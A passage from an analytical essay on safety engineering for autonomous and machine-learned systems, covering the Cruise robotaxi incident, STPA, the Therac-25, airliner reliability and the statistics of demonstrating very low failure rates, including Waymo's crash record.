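The remote staff, who were contractors, connected within five seconds and could see and hear the collision, but the car had started moving in less than two seconds. Blaming them for not stopping it would overlook the decision to let the car move without asking them. A bystander called the emergency services. Koopman found no sign that the remote staff or Cruise did, although the staff knew that the car had hit a pedestrian. The incident team took about two hours to upgrade the crash from "minor". Koopman recommends that companies script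 what remote staff must report, and to whom.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff who met officials planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody told them what they had missed. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise intended to mislead the officials. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (Axios, 2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its employees. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites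 a press report that the company paid the pedestrian more than $8 million.

The meetings belong in a safety analysis because Cruise kept its driverless cars on California's roads for three more weeks after the crash, and a regulator with better information could have reduced the risk to other people during that time. The meetings could not have affected her injuries, which happened within nine seconds.

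These findings are useful, and a fault tree limited to the car would have missed most of them. But the analysts already knew the outcome. Before the crash, engineers would have had to pick the scenario of a pedestrian under the car from a long list. Cruise's staff called a collision like this one an "insane hypothetical" even after it had happened.

### Applying systems theory to AI

Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. His example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers may make the model's outputs unbiased by some statistical measure, but if police use the predictions in a biased way, they will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already over-police. Those arrests then become training data, creating a feedback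 loop that a test of the model alone would not reveal.

Leveson's fourth lesson is that operators' errors are products of the environment they work in. Dobbe questions laws that rely on human oversight of AI, because the overseer may take the blame for a system they cannot control. Cruise's remote staff were nearly in that position for the first two seconds after the crash.

Dobbe also applies the model to Dutch public administration, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. A risk classification system had helped select them. In his analysis, the system used illegitimate inputs, had no model of what an accusation does to a family, and had no safeguard against error. The diagnosis is persuasive, though lawyers and journalists reached much of it without STAMP. STAMP would be useful in practice for making officials consider wrongful accusation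 as a hazard before they start.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and machines, while scores such as AUC describe a component. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for classifiers that measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. In one case, developers built a model to direct extra healthcare to the sickest patients and used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Black patients in the United States had spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

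Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that safety must start from scratch. Their recommendations come from older industries and include senior safety posts, traceable decisions and rewards for employees who raise awkward doubts. They also describe how Boeing cited a subsystem's success in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX, where it worked differently in important ways. Developers can make the same mistake when they move a trained model to a new setting.

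*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a related criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of general-purpose AI written by 96 experts. The report found that technical tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Dobbe considers this unsurprising because the tests were not designed to examine the setting in which people use a model. He welcomes the report's references to system safety but objects that the executive summary leaves them out. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

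His premises don't fully support that conclusion. If safety depends on the setting, nobody can call a model safe for every use, but its properties can still make many uses more or less dangerous. For example, any car is harder to make safe if its detector misses half of all pedestrians.

Researchers have also begun to study these methods on machine learning systems. Dobbe cites two examples from 2024: an empirical account of machine learning in the public sector by Delfos and colleagues, and work on hazard analysis for AI systems by Rismani and colleagues. He co-authored both, so neither is an independent test.

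### Scenarios without probabilities

STPA does not produce the failure rates that integrity levels require. It can show that a robotaxi might move with someone underneath, but not whether this will happen once in a thousand hours or once in a billion.

Leveson replies that people may understand risk better by means other than probabilities. Kroll and colleagues explain that the numbers can mislead when organisations multiply the supposedly low failure rates of individual components, even though the failures may be connected, then trust the tiny result and ignore the risk. Dulac and colleagues add that designers can often protect people without predicting every cause of an accident, for example by equipping a ship with lifeboats, which it needs whatever might sink it.

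The lifeboat argument works when a precaution does little harm, but robotaxis that wait for a remote check after every collision will sometimes block traffic or emergency crews. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced Cruise's decision to make its cars pull over by themselves. STPA identifies both moving and staying as potentially unsafe, but engineers need at least a rough idea of how often each would hurt someone to choose between them. They can use STPA to find the scenarios and other methods to estimate the frequencies, in which case STPA would be an addition to the established methods.

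### How strong is the evidence for STPA?

The *STPA Primer* claims that STPA finds more causes than traditional techniques, including many that involve no failure. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, calls the new methods more powerful and "orders of magnitude less expensive". These claims come from people who developed or promote the approach. Even if STPA does find more causes, that does not show that the products are safer, because engineers may not have time to address them all. A fairer comparison would have two similar teams analyze the same design, one using STPA and the other using older methods, and check their lists against the accidents that later occurred.

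The method also depends on the skill of its users. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of Leveson's earlier paper, calls STAMP demanding because analysts have to model a whole organisation as well as a machine. Thomas (2025) acknowledges in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that newcomers may get stuck on the last step, and proposes a more formal way to write scenarios and look for gaps. This should make analyses easier to review, but it cannot guarantee that the control structure includes everyone who matters. Dobbe advises extending the boundary as far as the conditions that designers have some control over.

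### Hollnagel's rival paradigm

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, proposes a different change in how the field thinks. He calls the established approach Safety-I and says it concentrates on what goes wrong. His alternative, Safety-II, studies what goes right, especially how people adapt to varying conditions.

Leveson attacks this proposal in *Safety III* (2020), calling it "a giant step backward". She says that in 40 years she has not met an industry that works as Hollnagel describes. For example, he writes that conventional analysis assumes designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong, but she points out that engineers routinely talk about "unknown unknowns". She also accuses him of confusing workplace safety with the safety of engineered products. In her view, designers must build resilience into the whole system rather than leave it to its operators.

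Her objection to the caricature is convincing, though in places she too relies on experience where data would be better. She also says Hollnagel ends by recommending that existing practices continue alongside the study of successes. If so, Safety-II supplements those practices, and it could be modestly useful for autonomous systems. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Designers who remove the driver need to know about such ordinary precautions, which accident reports rarely record because they usually work.

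Although Leveson calls for a new paradigm, she also writes in her reply that the systems approach is "not new". She says that American aerospace and defence engineers have used it since the 1950s and that her own work extends it to software and more complex systems. STPA therefore continues an existing tradition for those engineers, but car makers and AI developers who have concentrated on the reliability of components would have to change much more.

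## Do autonomy and learning differ in kind from earlier changes in engineering?

The systems approach that Leveson defends dates from the 1950s, when engineers were coping with the change from levers and relays to electronic controls. Software later began to replace both kinds of control. Each time, an assumption that safety engineers had relied on stopped being true. Their responses give some idea of whether autonomy and learning differ from those earlier changes in kind or only in degree.

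### From relays to electronics

A control circuit with five relays, which are switches operated by electromagnets, has 2⁵ = 32 combinations of open and closed, so an engineer can test them all. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, recalls that engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove design errors before use. Wear was then the only remaining cause of failure, so they could assume that a reliable machine was more or less a safe one.

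They also assumed that a reliable machine needed reliable parts, which were hard to make in electronics. Early computers ran on thousands of vacuum tubes, which burned out often. If a computer needs 5,000 tubes and each lasts 10,000 hours on average, one will fail about every two hours. According to *When Failure is an Option*, by the sociologist John Downer (2009), much Western military equipment was too unreliable at the time, and engineers were reaching the limit of what they could gain by improving each part.

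In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. If each of three machines is wrong with probability p, and they fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so the system is less than a thirtieth as likely to fail as any one machine. Engineers could also measure a part's failure rate in the laboratory and use this kind of calculation to claim a reliability for the whole system that no test could have shown directly.

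Engineers thus added redundancy and gave up the idea that a system can be no better than its parts. Most of the objections Downer collects come from later decades. Backup parts make a system more complicated, and the mechanism that decides which part has failed can itself fail. Critics also doubt that the parts fail independently. These are serious objections to the calculations, but few of the critics want to give up redundancy.

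### From electronics to software

Software does not wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes, so an identical backup gives no protection against them. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, the software produced a number too large for the guidance computer to handle. The computer shut down and passed control to its identical backup, which had the same problem and shut down a few milliseconds later. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

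Exhaustive testing also became impossible. A program that reads two 16-bit numbers has 2³² possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, even if the order in which inputs arrive makes no difference. Reliability stopped being a good guide to safety, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander showed. Leveson reports that almost all accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

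Safety engineers responded by treating software errors as systematic failures in the sense of IEC 61508. In principle, they stopped assigning failure rates to design mistakes, but Leveson complains that many industries still assign them. She argues that if engineers knew enough about a flaw to calculate how often it would cause an accident, they would know enough to remove it.

She contrasts this with SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. It accepts only evidence that someone can verify, which excludes predicted probabilities. Before the programme, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average, and by 2017 it had lost none of the submarines in the programme. The record is impressive, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from leaving out the probabilities.

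### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine is the best-known case of a safety method that lagged behind the technology. Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that an earlier model, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but it had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks too. An interlock prevents a dangerous action, such as switching on the beam with the wrong equipment in place. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software and did not duplicate all the hardware protection. A single programmer wrote the software. AECL's quality manager told users that it had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

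In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, based on three assumptions:

- Testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis would leave out any that remained.
- Programs do not deteriorate through wear, fatigue or copying.
- Computers make errors because of faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise.

The tree included a box for "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and one for "Computer selects wrong mode", with 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL justified neither number. Its analysts had treated the computer as an electronic part that might break. They were right that programs do not wear out, but they should have concluded from this that software needed a different kind of analysis.

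Between June 1985 and January 1987, the eleven Therac-25 machines in use gave six patients massive overdoses. Some of the software errors were race conditions, where the outcome depends on the order in which parts of a program run. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch and modified it. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, AECL then claimed in a risk assessment that the modification had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude. The assessment again left out the software.

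Others objected at the time. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor to check the position of the machine's turntable. In November 1985, before four of the six overdoses, a Canadian regulator asked AECL for more hardware interlocks.

AECL later included software in its fault trees, at a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes how the company based this figure on the software's past performance, and the results depended heavily on it. The physical changes were probably more useful. They included a hardware circuit that, according to Leveson and Turner, detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse, whatever the software is doing.

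The Therac-20 turned out to have one of the Therac-25's software errors, but its interlocks had kept the error from injuring anyone. This supports the engineers who want to extend established methods, because an old safeguard had protected patients from an error in a new kind of component. AECL removed the interlocks from the Therac-25 before it had a way to show that the software could replace them.

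In *How to Prevent Disasters* (2010), Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, suggests why the industry learned so little from these accidents. Civil engineers argue in advance why a structure should stand, so a collapse reveals a flaw in the argument. AECL had no such argument for its software. Jackson lists 17 deaths from a similar machine in Panama in 2001.

### Why airliners are so reliable

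AECL had also changed the machine's basic design, using a more compact way to accelerate electrons. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) helps to explain why a new design is risky even when its engineers are careful. American regulators require each critical system of an airliner to run for more than a billion flight hours, on average, before it fails. Downer argues that the tests and models they use to approve new aircraft cannot represent the world well enough to show that a system meets this requirement. Yet when thousands of the aircraft have flown for years, the reliability predictions usually prove about right.

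Downer's explanation is that regulators really judge a new airliner by the service record of similar earlier ones. Manufacturers keep the basic design stable. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also investigate accidents at great expense and correct the design. For example, airliners have oval windows because two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s after cracks formed at the corners of their square windows. Such lessons are usually specific, so they remain useful only if the next aircraft resembles the last.

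Commercial flying has become much safer. Downer, in a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, notes that commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929. At the same rate per mile, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 a year.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses a 1988 accident to show that engineers can learn some things only once an aircraft is in service. An 18-foot section of a Boeing 737's fuselage tore away over Hawaii and killed a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the skin into small panels so that any tear would stop at the edge of one or two. It had also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, without causing a major crack. But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The aircraft over Hawaii was 19 years old and badly glued, and salt water had got between its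 metal sheets. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one long crack, which the panels could not stop.

Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", an accident caused by a reasonable engineering belief that turns out to be false. He expects such accidents to be more common in highly innovative designs, where engineers have less experience to correct their beliefs. His book *Rational Accidents* (2024) applies the argument to other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors. In his view, engineers who adopt a fundamentally different design give up what they learned from the old one and have to start almost from the beginning.

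Downer's main example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash. Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights in the same period. One crash is a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval for Concorde's crash rate runs from about one in 2 million flights to one in 9,000. But Downer also cites an estimate that a person could take a random airline flight every day for 19,000 years before the chance of dying in a crash passed 50%, which is a risk of roughly one in ten million per flight. On this rough comparison, even the lowest rate in Concorde's range is higher.

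A weakness of the argument is that nobody can say exactly how much change is too much. Downer mentions a study by Slayton and Spinardi in which many aviation engineers considered the move to composite materials radical. He replies that military use had already made the materials familiar. If so, engineers can safely adopt even a large innovation, provided they first gain experience with it where more risk is acceptable.

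### Can learned systems build up a comparable record?

Most of what programmers learned from past errors concerns hand-written code, so little of it applies to a pedestrian detector based on a neural network. Engineers can still use their experience of brakes, cameras and drivers. The break with past experience therefore affects one part of the car, whereas Concorde's designers had to change the wings, materials, landing gear and nose together.

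Manufacturers of learned systems can install the same software in many vehicles, so they could gain service experience much faster than Concorde's operators did. Keeping the design stable is harder if developers keep retraining the network. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new aircraft than for "light modifications" but can never define a light modification perfectly. With a retrained network the boundary is even less clear, because a small change to the training data may cause a large change in behaviour in some rare situation. (Whether old test results still count after an update is a further problem.)

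Engineers may also learn less from each failure. After the accident over Hawaii, they knew to look for rows of small cracks in old, corroded fuselages. When SMIRK missed the construction worker, its developers could have added pictures of construction workers to the training data, but that would not have told them which features the network had relied on.

Still, a manufacturer doesn't have to retrain constantly and could keep one version for years. Developers also keep some knowledge when they retrain, because they can save their images and test every new version on the situations in which an old one failed. They learn more about the road than about the network this way. Nobody has shown that this approach can make a system as reliable as an airliner, and Downer considers that level of reliability almost unique among dangerous technologies.

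Learned systems also lack the long military trial that composite materials had. Driver aids may be the nearest substitute, because they put trained detectors on public roads with a person in charge. But the resulting safety record reflects the detector and the driver together, so a manufacturer that removes the driver cannot assume the record still applies.

### Four machines compared

Comparing four machines helps separate the effects of learning from those of autonomy. The Therac-25 had neither, and London's Docklands Light Railway is autonomous but doesn't use machine learning. An emergency brake with a trained detector uses machine learning but leaves a driver in charge, and a robotaxi has both learning and autonomy.

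| | Therac-25 | Docklands Light Railway | Learned emergency brake | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers specify its functions in advance? | Yes | Yes | Not the detector | Not perception, and only part of the driving |
| Is a person there to catch errors? | Yes, but without the necessary information | No driver | Yes, for some errors | No driver |
| Are the surroundings controlled? | Yes | Largely | No | No |
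| Main difficulty | Mistakes in design and requirements | Safe responses without a driver | Unpredictable detection errors and inattentive drivers | All of these together |

The Therac-25 accidents show that a supervisor is little use without the right information. When the first injured patient said the machine had burned her, the technician replied that this was impossible. The operators had no independent way to check the dose.

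The Docklands Light Railway runs without drivers, so its designers had to decide in advance what a train should do when something fails. They could do this because the protected tracks and the signalling system keep the railway's surroundings simple. A designer can write a rule such as "do not enter a section of track that another train occupies" and test whether the trains obey it. McDermid and colleagues say that such railways have good safety records. Removing the driver did not require a new way to establish safety, so autonomy alone does not make the established methods inadequate.

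Engineers cannot fully specify the detector in the learned emergency brake, but the driver can make up for some of its errors. The driver's help becomes less dependable as the system improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes up the idea again. The more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the person who has to step in when it fails, and the less practice that person gets. A driver whose car has braked correctly for years may be slow to notice a pedestrian it misses.

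In a robotaxi, each difficulty rules out a way of handling another. Engineers can compensate for an imperfect detector with an attentive driver, or for a missing driver with a protected track, but a robotaxi on a city street has neither. In the Cruise crash, the software misclassified the collision, and nobody in the car could notice the mistake before the car drove on.

The comparison also shows that a system's surroundings matter as much as its autonomy or learning. If a driverless railway used a trained camera system to look for people on the track, engineers would have a component whose behaviour they had not specified, but they could still limit where it worked and what it had to recognise.

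### The case for a difference in kind

The best argument for a difference in kind is that machine learning developers, as McDermid and colleagues point out, do not define the objective directly. Through the two earlier changes, people still decided beforehand what a system would do, whether they used relay circuits, electronic circuits or programs. When the Therac-25 delivered an overdose, engineers knew what it should have done and could look for the code that did something else. If flawed requirements cause most software accidents, programmers can write better ones, but developers of a pedestrian detector have no complete requirement to correct.

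Open surroundings make this harder because a robotaxi's designers have to prepare for situations they cannot list, whereas the railway's designers could limit what a train would meet.

People have also handed machines a different kind of task. Earlier machines took over movement and calculation, while an operator judged whether the machine was designed for the situation. A robotaxi has to make that judgement itself.

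### Precedents and what they relied on

The best case for a difference of degree is that each part of this argument has a precedent. Aircraft engineers have long approved fuselages whose behaviour they could measure but not fully predict. The aluminium alloys in a 737 have no clear stress level below which they are safe from fatigue. According to Downer, engineers admit that even their most elaborate calculations of fatigue in working aircraft are informed guesses. The accident over Hawaii resembles distribution shift, because Boeing had tested a fuselage in conditions unlike those the aircraft flew in.

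Engineers have also built machines for conditions they could not foresee. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. As Downer recounts, nobody had considered ash, and the industry had taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. Machines have taken over some judgements too. When an airliner loses an engine, an electronic system detects the failure, cuts off the fuel and adjusts the rudder.

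But each of these precedents relied on something that a robotaxi lacks. The 737's engineers had decades of experience with aluminium in a stable design. The 747 had a crew, who landed it in Jakarta after it left the cloud and the engines restarted. The electronic system that responds to an engine failure performs a well-defined task with pilots in the cockpit. Engineers have managed without a complete specification, a predictable environment or a human operator, but these examples do not show that they can manage without all three at once.

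### How differences of degree can defeat a method

Modest changes can combine to increase risk greatly. Suppose a dangerous situation leads to an accident only if the designers did not anticipate it, the testers did not find it and the operator does not step in. If each misses one situation in a hundred, and the misses are independent, one in a million gets past all three. If each instead misses one in ten, all three still work most of the time, but one situation in a thousand gets through, a thousand times as many as before. If the tolerable limit were one in 100,000, engineers could have accepted this change in any one of the three, but a change in two would have exceeded the limit.

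The calculation is probably too optimistic, because the misses are unlikely to be independent. If nobody thought of a pedestrian in an unusual costume, she may be missing from the requirements, the training images and the test images.

The Therac-25 was a small example of this effect. Either sound software or the old interlocks might have protected the patients, but the machine had neither.

People who see only differences of degree can therefore be right about each change while the method still fails for the robotaxi as a whole. This means engineers do not have to solve every problem at once. They could run driverless vehicles on a fixed route with barriers, which would bring them closer to the Docklands Light Railway, or keep one trained model in service long enough to learn from its failures. Each option gives up some of the flexibility that led manufacturers to use learning and autonomy.

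## Can very low failure rates be demonstrated for a learned system?

A manufacturer that keeps one trained model in service can learn from its failures, but the rarer the failures are, the longer it has to wait for one. Testing before approval has the same problem. For the lowest failure rates in safety standards, the necessary tests would take longer than any company could run them. This is true whether or not the system is learned, so demonstrating such rates depends largely on what evidence engineers have besides testing.

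### How much testing a failure rate needs

Suppose a component has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial, and it passes n independent trials without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be very unlikely, so engineers can rule out every value of p that gives it a chance below 5%. The largest value left is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

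For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the component fails less than once in a hundred trials. The same calculation applies to hours of operation. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of running one unit. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

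Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the RAND Corporation, applied the rule to cars in *Driving to Safety*. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so an autonomous fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years.

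Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which people will use the system, so a million test miles on dry roads are weak evidence of how safely a car will drive in snow.

### The limit in ordinary software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked out what this limit means for programs such as aircraft flight controls. They used a common requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

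Butler and Finelli then considered ways to shorten the testing time. Programmers normally correct each error they find, so the failure rate falls as testing continues, and statisticians had developed models to predict how far it would fall. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. One of them failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. By extrapolation, the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

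Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million executions, runs once a second and fails independently of the others, the majority will be wrong about once in a hundred million hours. If failures are not independent, it could be wrong as often as once in a hundred hours. Knight and Leveson had already tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers also cannot confirm independence in a system that seems reliable enough, because if shared errors occur once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century will probably miss them.

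Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a day in use and testers can try ten inputs a second, they could show that it meets the requirement after about 16 months of testing. Developers of an emergency brake gain a similar advantage from a simulator, because they can skip the hours in which no pedestrian appears. But these tests measure how often the brake fails with simulated pedestrians, which may differ from how often it fails with real ones.

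Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit by a Bayesian argument, which starts from an engineer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. If the engineer begins with no firm opinion about the failure rate and the program then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is

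t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half, so a program that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another. Someone who trusts it for a billion hours after a year of tests must be basing nearly all of that trust on something other than the tests.

### What engineers relied on in place of tests

Standards writers know that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top integrity level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects, because its writers had no confidence in the results.

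Manufacturers have not always been careful when claiming very low failure rates. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Airbus salespeople quoted a 10⁻⁹ probability of catastrophic failure per flight for electronic flight controls. Littlewood asked how they had turned "that requirement into a claimed fact". Strigini also points out that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. Engineers seem to have built extremely reliable systems without being able to demonstrate that reliability in advance.

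They did so with three kinds of support, one of which was the development process. If programmers derive each line from a requirement and reviewers check it, a short program may contain no dangerous errors at all. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this "possible perfection". Engineers who have good reason to think a program is perfect do not need a billion hours to measure its failure rate. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect learned model exists for any real task, since testers find failures in such models so easily. A careful process can reduce a pedestrian detector's errors, but nobody expects it to eliminate them.

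Engineers also relied on simplicity to support claims of very low failure rates. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler advised engineers of life-critical computers to choose designs they could analyse, with few parts that interact in simple ways. Even SMIRK's small detector has millions of parameters, and engineers cannot simplify it much without making it worse at detecting people.

Engineers also relied on service experience with similar designs, which Downer considers the real basis of confidence in airliners. Experience with earlier versions of a network is harder to apply when developers keep retraining it.

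Each of these supports is weaker for a learned component, so engineers have to rely more on measurement, which Butler and Finelli found cannot establish the lowest failure rates.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

A 5% error rate on images and a requirement of 10⁻⁹ have different units, so the gap between them can't be measured by subtracting one from the other. The National Academies committee compared them as 95% against 99.99999999%, and thought that statistical learning alone could essentially never close the gap. (The second percentage corresponds to 10⁻¹⁰, so it has one nine too many.)

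Bensalem and colleagues explain what kind of quantity an error rate is. Let O(x) be the probability that the system meets input x in use, and let e(x) be 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The expected error rate is

G = Σ e(x) · O(x)

They point out that this equals the probability of failure on demand, which IEC 61508 uses for functions that act only occasionally. Level 1 of the standard allows such a function to fail between 1% and 10% of the times it has to act. A 5% error rate would fall within that range, but a detector that processes several images a second acts more than occasionally.

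To convert errors per image into dangerous failures per hour, engineers need to know how often the car meets a pedestrian it must brake for, how many images the detector can miss before the car brakes too late, and whether the misses come together. They also need to know how often something else, such as a driver, prevents the accident. The calculation is then

failures per hour = encounters per hour × P(fatal run of misses) × P(nothing else prevents harm)

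where a fatal run is one long enough to delay braking too much.

Suppose a driverless car has to brake for a pedestrian once every hundred hours, and does so in time unless its detector misses the pedestrian in five images in a row. The detector misses the pedestrian in 5% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, and the car fails about 3 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. If the detector instead misses 5% of pedestrians in every image and detects the rest in every image, its error rate is still 5%, but the car fails 5 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is 160,000 times as often.

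Real detectors fall somewhere between the two, and the evidence from SMIRK is discouraging. Successive images of the same person look alike, and with its out-of-distribution check switched on, SMIRK missed the construction worker far more often than it missed anyone else. The limit on false alarms, 0.1% per image, also has to be converted to an hourly rate. At ten images a second, it would allow 36 false alarms an hour if the detector ran all the time. The detector runs only when the radar detects an object ahead, so the true number depends on how often that happens.

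The committee's pessimism about learning alone is still reasonable. Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's expected error into a part that better training could remove, a part that a better network design could remove, and a part that no classifier could avoid with the same inputs. If an image is so dark and blurred that two people disagree about whether it shows a pedestrian, more training will not resolve the ambiguity, and engineers would need a better camera or a different sensor.

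A single error rate also depends on the mix of situations in which it was measured. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tested a recent detector on 24,650 appearances of people in driving images. The detector found 65% of them overall and about the same share on clear days, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The 95% confidence interval for that last group is about 8% to 45%, so the detector is clearly worse in such fog, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

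These figures include many distant people and come from a standard collection of images, so they should not be read as the miss rate of a car in service. But they do show why Herd and colleagues reject a single failure rate and instead divide the operational domain into situations, estimate a rate for each, and weight the rates by how often each situation occurs. This leaves the overall estimate unchanged but makes their measure of its uncertainty 21 times as large. A weakness of the method is that the system has to recognise which situation it is in. When they deliberately assigned some clear-day results to foggy dawns, the detector appeared better in fog than it was.

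### What Waymo's record can settle

The largest body of evidence about learned systems on public roads comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco area. That is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

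Waymo compares its crashes, whoever caused them, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company estimates the human rate from police reports and local mileage, then applies a 32% correction because drivers do not report every minor injury crash. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

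In the latest figures, Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77. The counts in the table follow from these rates and the reductions Waymo reports. The row for deaths uses Kalra and Paddock's national rate.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% fewer (79% to 85%) |
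| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 6 or 7 | about 92 | 93% fewer (roughly 85% to 98%) |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer (85% to 99%) |
| Deaths | at least 1 | about 3 | unsettled (99% fewer to 88% more, if there was only one) |

The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human figures as exact. On that assumption, the record is enough to answer the question for injury crashes and probably for serious ones, though about three events are too few to give a precise percentage.

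Waymo's record does not settle the question for deaths. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper report, describes one death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Even if that was the only death in the record, a fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would have had a one-in-five chance of having no more than one. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers need about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 44 years at Waymo's present pace of 50 million miles a quarter, and a safer fleet would need longer.

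The record falls even further short of demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. If a type of accident has never happened in that time, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 300 times the airliner figure. Human driving causes deaths at about the same rate. Engineers can therefore hope to show that a robotaxi is as safe as a human driver, but they have no prospect of showing, by driving alone, that it is as safe as an airliner's flight controls.

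### Is the human benchmark fair?

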